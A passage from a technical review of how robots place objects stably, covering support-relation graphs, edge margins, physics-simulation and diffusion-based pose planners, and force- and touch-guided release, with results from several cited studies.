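| The same, plus uncertain top-down arrows | 93% | 93% |
| Side-by-side pairs counted as support, plus uncertain arrows | 79% | 99% |

They recommend the third method. The fourth has advantages for a robot that must not knock anything over, since it misses almost nothing and a false arrow only makes the robot take some extra care. Many of the remaining errors arose because one object hid part of another from the camera. The shape fitted to the partly hidden object was then too small and appeared to float, so the method found no support for it.

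Other work addresses the same weakness in the input. *Safe Robotic Manipulation to Extract Objects from Piles*, a doctoral thesis, deals with pose errors that make two solid objects overlap in the robot's model. It separates the objects with the smallest shifts its method can find, which also reduced the overall pose error. *Support Relation Analysis for Objects in Multiple View RGB-D Images* (2019) combines geometry with a static-equilibrium analysis of the whole structure and recovers most support relations without prior knowledge of the objects.

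Kartmann and colleagues use a common simplification in their reference graphs, deleting any arrow that a longer path already implies. If the table supports the coaster and the coaster supports the mug, a direct arrow from table to mug is redundant for someone planning what to remove. For placement, the deletion causes trouble. A mug with one side of its base on the table and the rest on the coaster has that direct arrow, and deleting it leaves the same graph as for a mug fully on the coaster. A graph that states a placement goal should therefore keep every direct contact that carries load.

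### Reading off a safe order

Given the graph, a robot can place objects in any order that puts each one down after all of its supporters. For a tray on a table, a bowl on the tray and a lid on the bowl, the order is tray, bowl, lid. To clear the table, the robot reverses the order and removes each object only once it supports nothing else.

A graph based on load alone can give an unsafe order. It would allow the robot to lift the jar off the overhanging board, since the jar carries nothing. Adding the top-down arrow prevents this, but then the board supports the jar and the jar supports the board. The robot can't build or take apart this arrangement one object at a time unless it holds the board in the meantime or first slides it further onto the table.

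Kartmann and colleagues wrote this into their robot's planning rules. The robot may lift A off B only if B supports A and A does not support B. If it is uncertain whether A supports B, the robot lifts A with one hand and places the other where it can catch B. This carries out the removal test on the real pile. Force sensors in the wrist detect whether B has dropped onto the second hand, and the software then corrects the graph. The team tested this on the humanoid ARMAR-III, shifting weights inside a container so that the box on top only sometimes held it in place. The robot caught the container when it fell and detected when it had stayed put.

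In their notation, the hand can also be a supporter. Lifting an object replaces the arrow from the pile with one from the hand. Releasing the object replaces the arrow from the hand with one from the intended supporter.

The order can also change as the robot works. Once the robot removes the middle trestle, the board depends on both of the others, so the robot has to recompute the graph after each removal. When some objects are hidden, the graph can hold only probabilities. Mojtahedzadeh and colleagues estimate these with machine learning and remove the object with the lowest expected loss.

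### How evaluators write the relation down

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, compared general-purpose robot policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. For each task, human operators assessed the trials against a written scale. One task was to put a mug on a coaster:

| Score | State of the mug |
|---|---|
| 0 | no meaningful progress |
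| 1 | grasped and lifted |
| 2 | at or above the coaster |
| 3 | touching the coaster, but not fully supported by it |
| 4 | fully supported by the coaster and released |

The last step distinguishes contact from load, which a check on the mug's position could not do reliably. The tilted mug with 30% of its weight on the table would get a 3, as would a mug that the gripper was still holding against the coaster when time ran out, so a 3 doesn't show which fault occurred.

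Nguyen and colleagues trained each policy on 100 demonstrations of the task and tested it in 25 trials on a Franka arm. The policy π0.5 succeeded in every trial. MolmoAct2 succeeded in 14 but earned 86% of the available points. Its 11 failures earned 30 points in total, and each could earn at most 3, so at least 8 of them must have ended with the mug touching the coaster without full support. G0.5 never succeeded and averaged 1.4 points per trial, so most of its attempts went wrong well before the coaster had to support the mug.

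Similarly, keys count as hung only if they stay on the hook after release with no support from the robot, and a plate must stand in a slot of the dish rack, fully supported by the rack. Both tasks were for a humanoid robot, and none of the five policies completed either. The criterion for stacking three paper cups, by contrast, requires only that two cups end up on top of the middle one.

### Relations learned from demonstrations

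Writing such a scale requires a person who knows which object should hold up which. In *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026), a robot learns the relevant relations from 12 successful demonstrations per task. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, lists the objects that matter, and the software treats every pair of them as a relation. The model also compares short image sequences and ranks the relations by importance at that stage.

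For each relation, the system then learns what the two objects' 3D points look like when the task is going well. During a run, it raises an alarm if a relation both looks unfamiliar and is important at that moment. Without the second condition, the false alarm rate rose from 11.6% to 69.8%.

Schneider and colleagues tested the system on 178 runs across three real tasks, and 135 of those runs failed. The system detected 58.5% of the failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes it correctly passed, was 73.4%, against 65.2% for the best of the other methods. Balanced accuracy was 82.3% on pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl, 71.4% on setting a fallen cup upright, and 66.7% on putting a cylinder into a small bowl, the task closest to ordinary placement. Two other methods did better on the cylinder task, where the system raised no false alarms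 but missed 30 of the 45 failures.

These relations describe how two objects look together, so they reflect load only to the extent that it affects the objects' appearance. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a small pose deviation can go undetected because it looks like a success, and that a fault in contact forces can go undetected if it leaves the geometry unchanged. A mug leaning 6 degrees because one side of its base missed the coaster could easily be such a case.

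## Choosing a release pose that ends in a stable rest

A keypoint target usually allows more than one pose. The upright-mug target, for example, allows any rotation about the vertical, and a task may accept many positions along a shelf. The object will stay in place after release in only some of these poses. The planner should choose one of those, preferably one where the object stays in place even if the arm misses the pose slightly.

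### Keeping away from the edge

The simplest precaution is to move the target away from places where a small error would matter. For example, suppose a robot is placing an upright box 6 cm deep on a level shelf, and the target puts the box's bottom centre 2 cm inside the shelf's front edge. The box's centre of mass is directly above its bottom centre, so if the robot releases the box 1 cm too far out, the centre of mass is still 1 cm inside the edge and the box stands. An error of 3 cm would put the centre of mass 1 cm past the edge, and the box would fall.

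The half-space constraint from kPAM can include this margin. Let $n$ be the horizontal unit vector that points out of the shelf and $b$ the position of the edge along it. The constraint

$$\langle n,\, T p_{\text{bottom}} \rangle \le b - d$$

then keeps the bottom centre at least a distance $d$ inside the edge. This distance has to cover the largest expected placement error, plus any amount by which the centre of mass is closer to the edge than the bottom centre is. The mug with the thick handle, whose centre of mass is 1.5 cm off its axis, would have only 0.5 cm left for error at the same 2 cm target.

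The right margin depends on how many failures the owner will accept. If the errors towards the edge follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm, the box falls in about 2.3% of placements with a 2 cm margin and 0.1% with a 3 cm margin. A larger margin also protects against pushes. If the box weighs 500 g and its centre of mass is 10 cm up, a push of about 1 N at that height tips it over the edge when the margin is 2 cm, but 0.5 N is enough after a 1 cm error towards the edge.

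Wingender, Dengler and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalized Placeability Metric for Model-Free Unified Pick-and-Place Reasoning*, slowly pushed a power drill, a mustard bottle and a cracker box towards a table edge until each one tipped. The drill tipped earlier in one direction than in the other because its centre of mass is off-centre. Tipping points predicted from the centre of mass in a CAD model did not always match the measured ones, because the calculation left out how the object actually touched the table. A margin calculated this way therefore needs some extra allowance.

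Adding margin takes almost no computing time, but it requires spare room. On a free-standing ledge 8 cm deep, no target can be more than 4 cm from both edges. In the slot of a plate rack, moving the plate away from one side brings it closer to the other. In such places, the planner has to work out which available poses are stable.

### Simulating the release

One way to find out is to release the object in a physics simulator. In 2011, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Learning to Place New Objects*, used two rules to judge the result. The simulation runs until the object's kinetic energy hardly changes from one time step to the next. The pose then passes if the object has barely moved:

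$$\lVert x_s - x_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert R_s - R_0 \rVert^2 < \delta$$

Here $x_0$ and $R_0$ are the position and orientation at release, $x_s$ and $R_s$ are those at the end, and $\delta$ is a small threshold.

The two rules can accept an unstable pose. A bottle near its balance point starts to fall so slowly that its kinetic energy hardly changes in the first few steps, so the simulation could stop while the bottle is still close to its starting pose.

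Simulation was also slow. In a randomly ordered list of candidates, the first good placement came 29th on average, so Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to rank the candidates before simulating any. It uses 120 measurements of the object and the placing area, such as the gaps between the object and the surface below it and how closely the surroundings enclose the object. Even when both the object and the placing area were new to the classifier, the first good placement came at rank 1.9 on average.

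The robot had no force or touch sensors. It placed plates, bowls and martini glasses on a flat surface, in two dish racks and in a holder that hangs glasses upside down. Placements were stable in 49 of 50 trials with familiar objects and places, and in 49 of 50 with new ones. In one failure, a bowl slid off a bump in a rack after a small displacement. In the other, a glass had slipped in the gripper and no longer fitted into the holder.

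Three of the stable placements with new objects were in the wrong orientation, typically a plate lying flat or at a slant in a rack meant to hold it upright. Simulation alone can't detect this error, because the plate is at rest. A keypoint target can exclude it by requiring the plate's axis to be horizontal. A release pose therefore has to meet the keypoint target and be stable in simulation.

The bowl example suggests that a planner should test small displacements as well as the exact pose. *SPOTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) applies such disturbances in a system that suggests where a remote operator should have the robot put an object. The system matches every object in the camera image to a known 3D mesh, rebuilds the scene in the MuJoCo simulator, and tries the new object at many points. It disturbs the object slightly after each placement and keeps the points where the orientation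 stays steady. A language model then helps select suitable places, such as the shelf that already holds similar items.

SPOTS measures orientation with a single number, the scalar part of a quaternion. This equals $\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the object's current orientation and a reference orientation. The number doesn't change when an object slides without turning, so the check can miss a book slipping off a shelf. It also changes little near the reference orientation, where a 10-degree tilt lowers it only from 1 to 0.996. The published acceptance rule compares each squared change with the variance of the same series, so only a series that never changes can pass. A reimplementation should use a fixed threshold and also check position.

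On three simulated dish racks, 85%, 85% and 95% of the suggested placements were stable, each five percentage points more than the best of three planners based on language models. The robot test was physically much easier. The robot had to put a snack on the correct one of three trays, and it succeeded in four of five trials under each of two sorting rules. It failed both times by choosing the wrong tray, so the test provides little evidence about whether the disturbances helped.

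### Searching for poses that survive a disturbance

Ferrad and colleagues provide better evidence for this. Their program, Placeit!, generates random starting poses of one object near another, discards those in which the two overlap, and simulates dropping the object from the rest. If the object is nearly motionless over the last steps of the simulation, the program stores its resting pose in an archive. The archive is divided into small ranges of position and orientation, and keeps only the steadiest pose found so far in each. The program then slightly alters the starting poses that led to these entries and repeats the process. This produces many different ways to place the same object.

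Some archived poses are too finely balanced to last on a real table. The disturbance filter, which nudges each settled object, is meant to remove them. To test it, Ferrad and colleagues had a Franka arm place objects in randomly chosen archived poses and in poses that had passed the filter. A trial succeeded only if the object came to rest much as it had in simulation, so ending in a different stable pose counted as a failure.

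| Task | Success, random poses | Success, filtered poses |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on table | 100% | 100% |
| Banana on table | 90% | 100% |
| Bowl on plate | 90% | 100% |
| Spoon in mug | 60% | 90% |
| Peg in hole | 56% | 78% |
| Screwdriver on support | 40% | 60% |
| Mug on hanger | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 62% | 90% |

Ferrad and colleagues don't report how many trials each figure represents, so the ten-point differences on the table and plate could each come from a single trial. The difference is clearer for the mug on the hanger, where none of the random poses succeeded and all of the filtered ones did. The filter helped least on the table and plate, which fits the earlier observation that mugs on flat surfaces nearly always stay up.

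Instability may not be the cause of the remaining failures with the peg and the screwdriver. Both tasks require a precise approach, and Placeit! plans only the final pose and leaves the approach to a standard motion planner.

### Scoring poses from a partial view

Placeit! needs a complete mesh of both objects. Wingender and colleagues calculate a stability score from an incomplete cloud of 3D points instead. Their method doesn't know the centre of mass, so it draws many guesses from a distribution fitted to the visible points. It projects each guess straight down and counts the fraction $p$ that lands inside the support polygon. The score is

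$$f(p) = \frac{\sigma(k(p-c)) - \sigma(k(0.5-c))}{\sigma(k(1-c)) - \sigma(k(0.5-c))}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $k$ sets how steeply the score rises and $c$ where the rise is centred. The score is 1 if all the guesses are inside the polygon and 0 if half of them are. Half is a natural limit because a symmetrical set of guesses centred exactly above a straight edge has half its points on either side, and an object in that position is about to tip.

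In the table-edge tests, the score dropped sharply near the point where the real object tipped, and the drop became steeper as the camera saw more of the surface. In simulation, the score also dropped near the angles at which objects toppled on a tilted support, about 23 degrees for the drill and 26.5 degrees for the cracker box. But like other checks that project the centre of mass, the score ignores friction. A real cracker box would slide before it reached 26.5 degrees unless its friction coefficient was at least 0.5.

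Wingender and colleagues also compared their method with UOP-Net, a neural network that predicts which side of an unfamiliar object to put down. They scanned four real objects from three directions, used each method to choose a side, and simulated the release. They then measured how far each object turned as it settled, with less turning indicating a better choice. The average turn with their method was between 2 and 6 degrees for all four objects. UOP-Net averaged between 10 and 24 degrees for the drill, the mustard bottle and a can of chips, but did slightly better on the cracker box, with 2 degrees compared with 3.5. With scans from only one direction, UOP-Net also did better on the mustard bottle.

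The full planner multiplies the stability score by scores for the grasp and for the gripper's clearance, because the robot must be able to reach a stable pose without hitting anything. In a demonstration on a real arm, keeping the object's orientation after a grasp from above would have made the arm collide with the shelf, so the planner turned the object onto another side. When the arm grasped the object from the side, the planner kept the original orientation. Wingender and colleagues report no success rate for these placements.

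### Generating poses with a diffusion model

A neural network can learn to produce good poses instead of scoring a long list of candidates. In *Generating Stable Placements via Physics-guided Diffusion Models*, Nadeau, Rogel and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a pose over 50 small steps. Nadeau and Kelly's contact-point planner supplied the training examples, 800 valid placements of a cube in each of four simulated scenes.

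The model learns only from geometry. To add physics, Nadeau and colleagues use static robustness, the largest force a point can take before anything moves. At every second step, they adjust the pose to reduce the loss

$$J(T) = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in O} \lvert n_i \cdot n_j \rvert \; e^{-\lVert s_i - T o_j \rVert / d} \; R_i$$

where $s_i$ are the scene points, $o_j$ the object's points, $n_i$ and $n_j$ the surface normals at those points, $R_i$ the robustness at each scene point, and $d$ a distance scale. The loss is lowest when the object's surfaces lie against the strongest parts of the scene. In a scene with a tabletop that tips easily, this draws the cube towards the middle.

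The formula can also favour impossible poses. Because it takes the absolute value of $n_i \cdot n_j$, two surfaces that face the same way count as much as two that face each other. A cube sunk into a slab until its base is level with the slab's underside would therefore get a good value. Nadeau and colleagues found that guidance increased the share of overlapping placements in some scenes, and suggest this is because a cloud of surface points doesn't show which side is solid.

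In each test, the model generated placements for a scene left out of its training data. On average, 65% of the placements were valid without guidance and 74% with it, where valid means that nothing overlapped and all forces balanced. The whole gain came from the cantilever, where the share rose from 47% to 84%, and a scene with two slabs on three legs, where it rose from 85% to 94%. The share fell slightly in the other two scenes. On the tippy table, only about a third of the placements were valid with or without guidance, so the system still has to run an equilibrium check on every placement it generates.

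Guidance had a clearer effect on how firmly the valid placements stood. With guidance, the weakest point of the finished scene could withstand 3.26 N on average, 56% more than without guidance (2.09 N) and 35% more than with the earlier planner (2.41 N). These are calculated values for one cube shape with evenly distributed mass. Nadeau and colleagues did not test the method on a robot or on objects that might slide or roll.

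### Letting the object settle into place

All the methods so far look for a pose that the object will keep. A planner can also allow for the object moving after release, as long as it comes to rest in the right place. On a cushion, some movement is unavoidable because the object sinks in.

Wang, Miller and Kamhoua use this approach in *Deformable Contact-Aware 3D Object Placement* (2026). Their system, DCAP, follows instructions such as putting a book on the top shelf, but it places virtual objects in 3D reconstructions of indoor scenes and does not involve a robot.

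DCAP first builds a release state, which here includes the object's size and the materials of the object and its support, as well as the object's pose and velocity at release. A language model identifies the support and estimates a realistic size for the object. A second model picks whichever of three rendered orientations best fits the instruction. The software then finds the target point on the surface and puts the object 3 cm above it. A simulator that handles both rigid and soft bodies lets the object fall for up to four simulated seconds.

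DCAP accepts the settled state if the object has come to rest on the intended support and meets limits on penetration, contact and position. The object may penetrate the support by no more than 1 cm on average, not counting the normal dent in a soft surface. At least half of the sampled contact points must lie on upward-facing parts of the support. The distance between the centre of mass and its target must be no more than 15% of the support's diagonal. For a shelf measuring 80 by 30 cm, that allows an error of about 13 cm, far more than most keypoint targets would allow.

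Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,063 combinations of instruction, object and scene, of which 1,923 were ordinary placements. The strongest competitor was their own reimplementation of FirePlace, a method that predicts the final pose directly.

| Measure, ordinary placements | FirePlace | FirePlace, then settling | DCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean penetration | 1.48 cm | 0.75 cm | 0.41 cm |
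| Share of contact points with valid support | 65% | 79% | 89% |
| Physical plausibility, rated by an AI model | 64.0 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Came to rest in time | – | 71% | 85% |

The middle column shows that settling can't correct a poor release state. If the object starts above the wrong part of the sofa, it comes to rest there. In a separate comparison, 42 people judged DCAP's results more physically natural than FirePlace's, but the two were much closer on whether the object was in the right place.

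The other 140 cases tested whether DCAP could recognise an impossible instruction, such as putting an oversized ball on a narrow shelf. It rejected 62 of the 76 impossible placements and accepted 52 of the 64 unusual but possible ones. For a robot, accepting 14 impossible placements would be more serious than rejecting 12 possible ones.

Most of the improvement came from beds, sofas and other soft supports. On shelves, tables and desks, simulating soft materials raised the plausibility rating only from 80.0 to 80.9, and 20% of the objects had not come to rest when the simulation ended. A robot that puts mugs on shelves would gain little from DCAP's soft-material simulation.

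A keypoint-based planner could distinguish the object's state at release from its settled state. It would apply the keypoint target to the settled state and search for a release state that leads there.

### Inputs and costs compared

The times below come from different computers and cover different steps, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Main inputs | Cost per placement | Robot result | Weak point |
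|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin | edge position, size of likely errors | negligible | – | needs spare room |
| Jiang and colleagues | complete shapes of object and placing area | about 2 simulations after ranking | 98 of 100 stable | simulates only the exact pose |
| Lee and colleagues | mesh of every object in the scene | 1.5 to 9 s | 8 of 10, on flat trays | misses sliding |
| Ferrad and colleagues | meshes, mass distribution | up to 100,000 simulated drops, done in advance | 90% with filter | relies on the simulator's contact model |
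| Wingender and colleagues | partial point cloud | about 14 s, including 3D reconstruction | demonstration only | ignores friction |
| Nadeau and colleagues | object models, robustness of the scene | 0.3 s | none | some scenes yield few valid poses |
| Wang and colleagues | reconstructed room, object mesh, assumed materials | 108 s | none | loose position limit |

For a box on a roomy shelf, a target margin and an equilibrium check are enough. Simulation is more useful for racks and hangers, where the filtered poses from Placeit! did much better than the random ones.

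### When mass, friction and shape are guesses

A simulation predicts what would happen to the objects in its model, which may differ from the real ones. In *CORN*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to push and topple objects into a goal pose. They note that a robot's sensors generally can't supply an unfamiliar object's full geometry, mass and mass distribution, and they avoid part of the problem by assuming that the goal pose is already stable. A placement planner has to choose that pose, so it must use estimates of these properties.

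On a soft support, an error in the estimated mass changes how far the object is predicted to sink. DCAP estimates mass from the object's volume and a standard density for its material. If it treated a two-litre cereal box as solid cardboard, it would estimate a mass of 1.4 kg, far more than that of a real box. It would also put the centre of mass in the middle, although the contents of a half-empty box lie at the bottom.

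Friction errors are harder to notice. DCAP's material library gives ceramic a static friction coefficient of 0.40, so a simulated mug stays on the 15-degree draining board, which requires only 0.27. It also stays after any number of small disturbances, because they don't change the coefficient. A real mug with a wet base may still slide off. The disturbances in SPOTS and Placeit! shift the object's pose, so they test for errors in position but not in friction.

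Errors in shape can use up a target margin. Wang and colleagues reconstruct their rooms at a nominal resolution of 2 cm. A 2 cm error in the position of a shelf edge would eliminate the entire margin in the box example, even if the arm made no error.

Even with a detailed scan, how a simulator models contact can distort its stability estimates. Ferrad and colleagues found that a scanned mug in the Bullet simulator moved much more after a disturbance when upside down than when upright. They expected the two poses to be about equally stable in reality, and traced the difference to how Bullet modelled contact between the scanned mesh and the table. A planner that relied on this ranking would reject good upside-down placements.

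A planner can allow for some of these errors by repeating the simulation with different values and keeping only the poses that are stable in every run. Testing three friction coefficients and five positions for the centre of mass takes 15 runs per candidate, or almost 14 minutes at DCAP's average of 54 seconds per simulation. For rigid objects, the equilibrium check can cover the same 15 combinations in little more than a second, at the speed Nadeau and Kelly reported. The planner can therefore use this check to discard most candidates and simulate only the few that pass.

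## Letting go without disturbing the object

Even when a planner chooses a stable pose, the robot can disturb the object while putting it down. The robot lowers the object until it touches the support, lets the support take the weight, opens its fingers and backs away. The object can shift at any of these steps.

A force sensor in the robot's wrist can follow the weight as it moves from gripper to support. Take the 500 g box from the slope example, with its centre of mass 10 cm up, and put it on a level shelf:

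| Moment | Upward force from gripper | Upward force from shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Carried above the shelf | 4.9 N | 0 N |
| Just after first contact | 3.9 N | 1.0 N |
| Weight fully on the shelf | 0 N | 4.9 N |
| Arm pressing down | −10 N | 14.9 N |

The fingers should open when the gripper's force is zero. If they open earlier, the box drops or rocks the rest of the way, and if they open later, the shelf or the arm can spring back.

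The sensor's reading may also include the gripper's own weight, so the robot needs a reference reading with the object in the air. In a weighing task from *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI agents that control a robot, an agent lifted three mugs with the same commands, and the sensor read 8.6, 12.2 and 6.9 N. Calculating each mug's weight would require a reading for the empty gripper, but the 5.3 N difference between the highest and lowest readings means the heaviest mug weighs about 540 g more than the lightest.

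### Approach and first contact

If the fingers open too high, the object lands with energy that can tip it. For the box to topple over an edge of its 6 cm base, its centre of mass must first rise by

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 10^2} - 10 = 0.44\ \text{cm}$$

A fall of more than 4.4 mm supplies enough energy to topple the box. Wang and Hauser used a 1 cm drop in their packing simulations, more than twice that height. A box that lands flat loses most of this energy in the impact, but one that lands on an edge turns part of it into rotation.

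The object should therefore be level when it touches down. In *Tactile Sensing for Stable Object Placing* (2023), Lach, Funk and colleagues fitted a TIAGo robot's two fingers with touch sensors, each measuring pressure on a 16 by 16 grid. Their neural network, PlaceNet, estimates the object's tilt in the grip from the pressure pattern, and the arm turns to correct it. The arm also keeps the object lower than the wrist so that it reaches the table first. The robot then lowers its torso until the touch readings jump, opens the gripper and rises again.

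On the two shapes used for training, PlaceNet succeeded in 90% of 40 placements with touch alone and 20% with the wrist force sensor alone. On seven household objects new to the network, touch alone gave 85% success over 140 placements, with an average angle error of about 5 degrees where the team could measure it. At that tilt, one side of a 7 cm wide can touches the table while the other is still 6 mm above it. Because the gripper opens at first contact, the can then has to rock down onto its base. Most objects still settled correctly, including a lipstick in 18 of 20 trials.

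The release should trigger only when the jump in the readings exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, a jolt from the arm's own motion can trigger the release in mid-air, and if it is too high, the arm presses the object into the support. Suppose the shelf is a wire rack that gives 1 mm for every 2 N, and the arm presses with 10 N. The rack then stores 0.025 J, slightly more than the 0.022 J needed to topple the box. Only part of that energy would go into tipping the box, but the robot can avoid the problem by easing off until the pressing force is gone before it opens its fingers.

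### Letting the support take the weight

Force sensing can also test stability directly. If the gripper exerts no force or torque on the object, the support must already be balancing the weight alone. The robot can check this without knowing the object's mass, the friction or the shape of the surfaces.

However, a zero reading doesn't measure the stability margin. Even the pencil balanced on its point would give a zero reading while the fingers held it, because their squeezing forces cancel at the wrist.

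Lerner, Tam and Equi (2024), in *Precise Object Placement Using Force-Torque Feedback*, used this principle for stacking. Their arm lowers an object until it meets clear resistance, then works out where the contact is. The object is nearly at rest, so the support's force $F_N$ follows from its weight $F_g$ and the arm's push $F_{\text{push}}$:

$$F_N = -(F_g + F_{\text{push}})$$

If $\tau$ is the torque of that force about the centre of mass, the contact's offset along the surface is

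$$r_T = \frac{F_N \times \tau}{\lVert F_N \rVert^2}$$

The arm lifts the object slightly, shifts it so that its centre of mass is above the contact point, and tries again. It releases the object once the torque is close to a reference reading from pressing the same object onto flat ground.

The team ran 46 trials, mostly with shuffleboard pucks and squares of fibreboard. In 16 of them the first position was stable, and the robot detected this every time. It succeeded in only 17% of the other 30, where it had to adjust the position. It failed on sloping surfaces because the method could not tilt the object to match the slope.

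Much of the remaining difficulty comes from torques too small to measure reliably. If a 100 g puck rests on a point 5 mm from its centre, its weight produces a torque of only about 0.005 N·m. Pressing with an extra 10 N raises this to about 0.055 N·m. Lerner and colleagues found that noise hid the torque at first contact, but that after a 10 N press the readings showed which way to move badly offset pucks. The suggested shifts ended within 1 cm of the best position. Near balance, the suggested direction was random, so the arm could move a nearly centred puck further off centre. They also assumed that the centre of mass was midway between the fingers, so any error in the grasp directly affected the estimate.

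One proposed remedy is to loosen the grip slowly and watch how the object begins to move. This would test the object under its own weight, whereas pressing down hard adds a load that disappears at release.

### Estimating the contact patch

The formula for $r_T$ gives only the average position of the support force, which can be the same for a puck lying flat on a wide block and a puck balanced on a narrow ridge. The robot needs the outline of the contact area to tell them apart.

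In *Estimation of Extrinsic Contact Patch for Stable Placement*, Ota, Jha and colleagues (2024) had a robot stack irregular pieces from the game Bandu. The robot pressed the held piece gently onto the one below while a touch sensor tracked 63 markers on a soft gel and a wrist sensor recorded force and torque. From these readings, a neural network estimated the probability of contact at many points on the held piece's underside. The likely contact points gave an estimate of the support polygon, the outline enclosing the contact area. If the piece's centre of mass was inside it, the gripper could let go. If not, the rule was to move the piece by up to 3 mm to enlarge the contact and press again.

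The team recorded presses at 1,681 positions for each of six pairs of pieces and tested each network on the bottom piece it had trained with and on the other bottom piece.

| Measure | Same bottom piece | Other bottom piece |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of estimated and true contact patch | 88.2% | 41.4% |
| Correct judgement of stability | 88.2% | 63.1% |
| Agreement with best direction to move (1 = exact) | 0.99 | 0.63 |

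An agreement of 0.63 corresponds to an error of about 50 degrees. The networks had mostly learned the tactile signals from one pair of pieces, which is not enough for a robot that handles new shelves and dishes. The accuracy figure also combines two errors with different consequences. Judging an unstable piece stable makes it fall, while the opposite error only requires another press. Ota and colleagues planned to combine several touches to make the judgement more reliable.

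On familiar pieces, the wrist sensor alone gave a better overlap than the touch sensor alone, 85.5% against 78.5%. PlaceNet had the opposite result because it measured the object in the air, where no support force acts on it and the wrist sensor has much less to measure.

### A safety check that stopped the arm too soon

Many robots use a simpler signal that indicates whether the gripper still holds something. If the signal drops out while the arm is carrying a mug, the mug has usually slipped. As the arm lowers the mug onto a tray, the signal could also drop out because the tray has begun to support the mug or has shifted it in the fingers.

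Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Drives Reuse*, report a case where a check for a held object spoiled a placement. In their system, UniCraft, AI models write robot programs and revise a shared library of skills after failures. One revision stopped the arm whenever the gripper no longer detected a held object. This revision passed tests on eight training cases without losing any earlier success, but the one newly successful attempt had never triggered the check.

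The fault appeared in CoffeeSetupMug, a simulated task in which the robot puts a mug on the tray under a coffee machine's outlet. The team replayed a previously successful program twice from the same starting state, once with the check and once without it. The results were identical for the first 51 commands. With the check, the arm then stopped descending too soon, and the mug ended up outside the tray when the program later opened the gripper. Without it, the mug went down onto the tray and the task succeeded. This comparison identifies the cause of one failure but does not measure how often such a check does harm.

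The program also released the mug after an incomplete descent. Other UniCraft programs open the gripper only if the lowering motion has reached its target. With that rule, the robot would have kept hold of the mug and could have tried again.

UniCraft tried a revision that gave each phase of the task its own grip check, and successes in its tests fell from 30 to 26 out of 54. Another revision removed a general rule for aborting on load, and successes fell from 30 to 28. The system discarded both revisions, although differences this small could be due to chance.

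### Opening the fingers

Two fingers hold an object by pushing on it in opposite directions. If one finger leaves first, only friction and the object's weight resist the other's push. A push of about 1.5 N at the height of its centre of mass, or 7.5% of a 20 N grip, starts to tip the 500 g box on the shelf. A soft fingertip may expand by only a millimetre or two, so the box would more often rock or turn slightly than fall, but that is enough to unseat a lid. When this fault occurs, touch sensors measure pressure dropping to zero on one finger before the other, and the wrist sensor measures a sideways force.

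Release timing matters just as much when the robot passes the object to another hand instead of placing it on a shelf. In *SynManDex*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated handovers and placements by a two-armed robot with multi-fingered hands, with 24 trials of each task. One failure category is release slip, in which the object slips because the first hand lets go before the receiving hand fully supports it.

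| Simulated task | Valid grasp before release | Complete success | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover, left to right | 21 of 24 | 17 of 24 | release slip |
| Handover, right to left | 20 of 24 | 16 of 24 | uneven contact between the hands |
| Table to target area | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 | object overshot the target |
| Placement with second hand supporting | 21 of 24 | 17 of 24 | second hand let go too late |
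| From clutter into a bin | 18 of 24 | 14 of 24 | object partly hidden |

At least 20 of the 38 failures came after a valid grasp, with at least four in every task. The table lists only the main failure for each task, so it doesn't show how many failures came from the object slipping at release. The same slip can happen at a shelf if the fingers open as soon as the object touches it, while the gripper is still carrying most of the weight.

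An open gripper doesn't prove that the object is free. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots by writing code, uses simulator records to locate failures. It counts an object as carried if both fingers touch it at some point and it moves at least 3 cm with the arm while shifting no more than 3 cm relative to the gripper. After the object arrives, the benchmark treats an open gripper as evidence of release. But a plate can lie on the lower finger of an open gripper and still move with it. A robot could catch this by repeating the carrying test with a tighter limit during the first few centimetres of the retreat, because a released object should stay behind.

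### Backing away

After release, the fingers are still close to the object on both sides. If the arm leaves at an angle, a finger can strike the object and knock it over. If one finger is inside a mug's handle, moving straight up lifts the mug again. The safest path usually keeps a gap between each finger and the object until the fingers have cleared it.

A mobile robot must also keep its body still. In a simulated breakfast task, a UniCraft program raised the robot's torso only after the arm had retreated from the croissant it had placed. The weighing task in LIBERO-Agent likewise required the mug to be both released and clear of the gripper.

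### When the gripper cannot reach the final pose

A robot can't lower some objects all the way to the surface while gripping them. If it holds a tower near the base, its forearm may hit the table before the tower does. It can grip a wide plate only by the edge, with one finger underneath, and that finger keeps the plate from lying flat.

*Object Placement as Inverse Motion Planning* (Holladay, Barry and colleagues, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2013) treats opening the gripper and backing away as one action with three possible outcomes: the object falls straight down into place, tips over, or stays on a finger and moves with the retreating gripper. The planner first chooses a reachable release pose, at or above the goal, that makes a straight fall most likely. It then works out which way the object would probably tip or move and puts the robot's free hand there to block it.

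For an object that no longer rests on the gripper and has not passed its balance point, the planner estimates the probability of tipping as

$$P_{\text{tip}} = \frac{\lvert \theta - \theta^* \rvert}{2\pi} + \frac{z - z^*}{2}$$

where $\theta$ and $z$ are the object's angle in radians and height in metres at release, and $\theta^*$ and $z^*$ are their values at the goal. If the object still rests on a finger, the same expression gives the probability of dragging.

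Holladay and colleagues tested the planner on a two-armed PR2 robot, with ten trials for each combination:

| Object | Dropped from 5 cm | Planned release, one hand | Planned release, second hand as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of toy bricks | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Plastic plate | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Paper plate | 0 | 2 | 10 |

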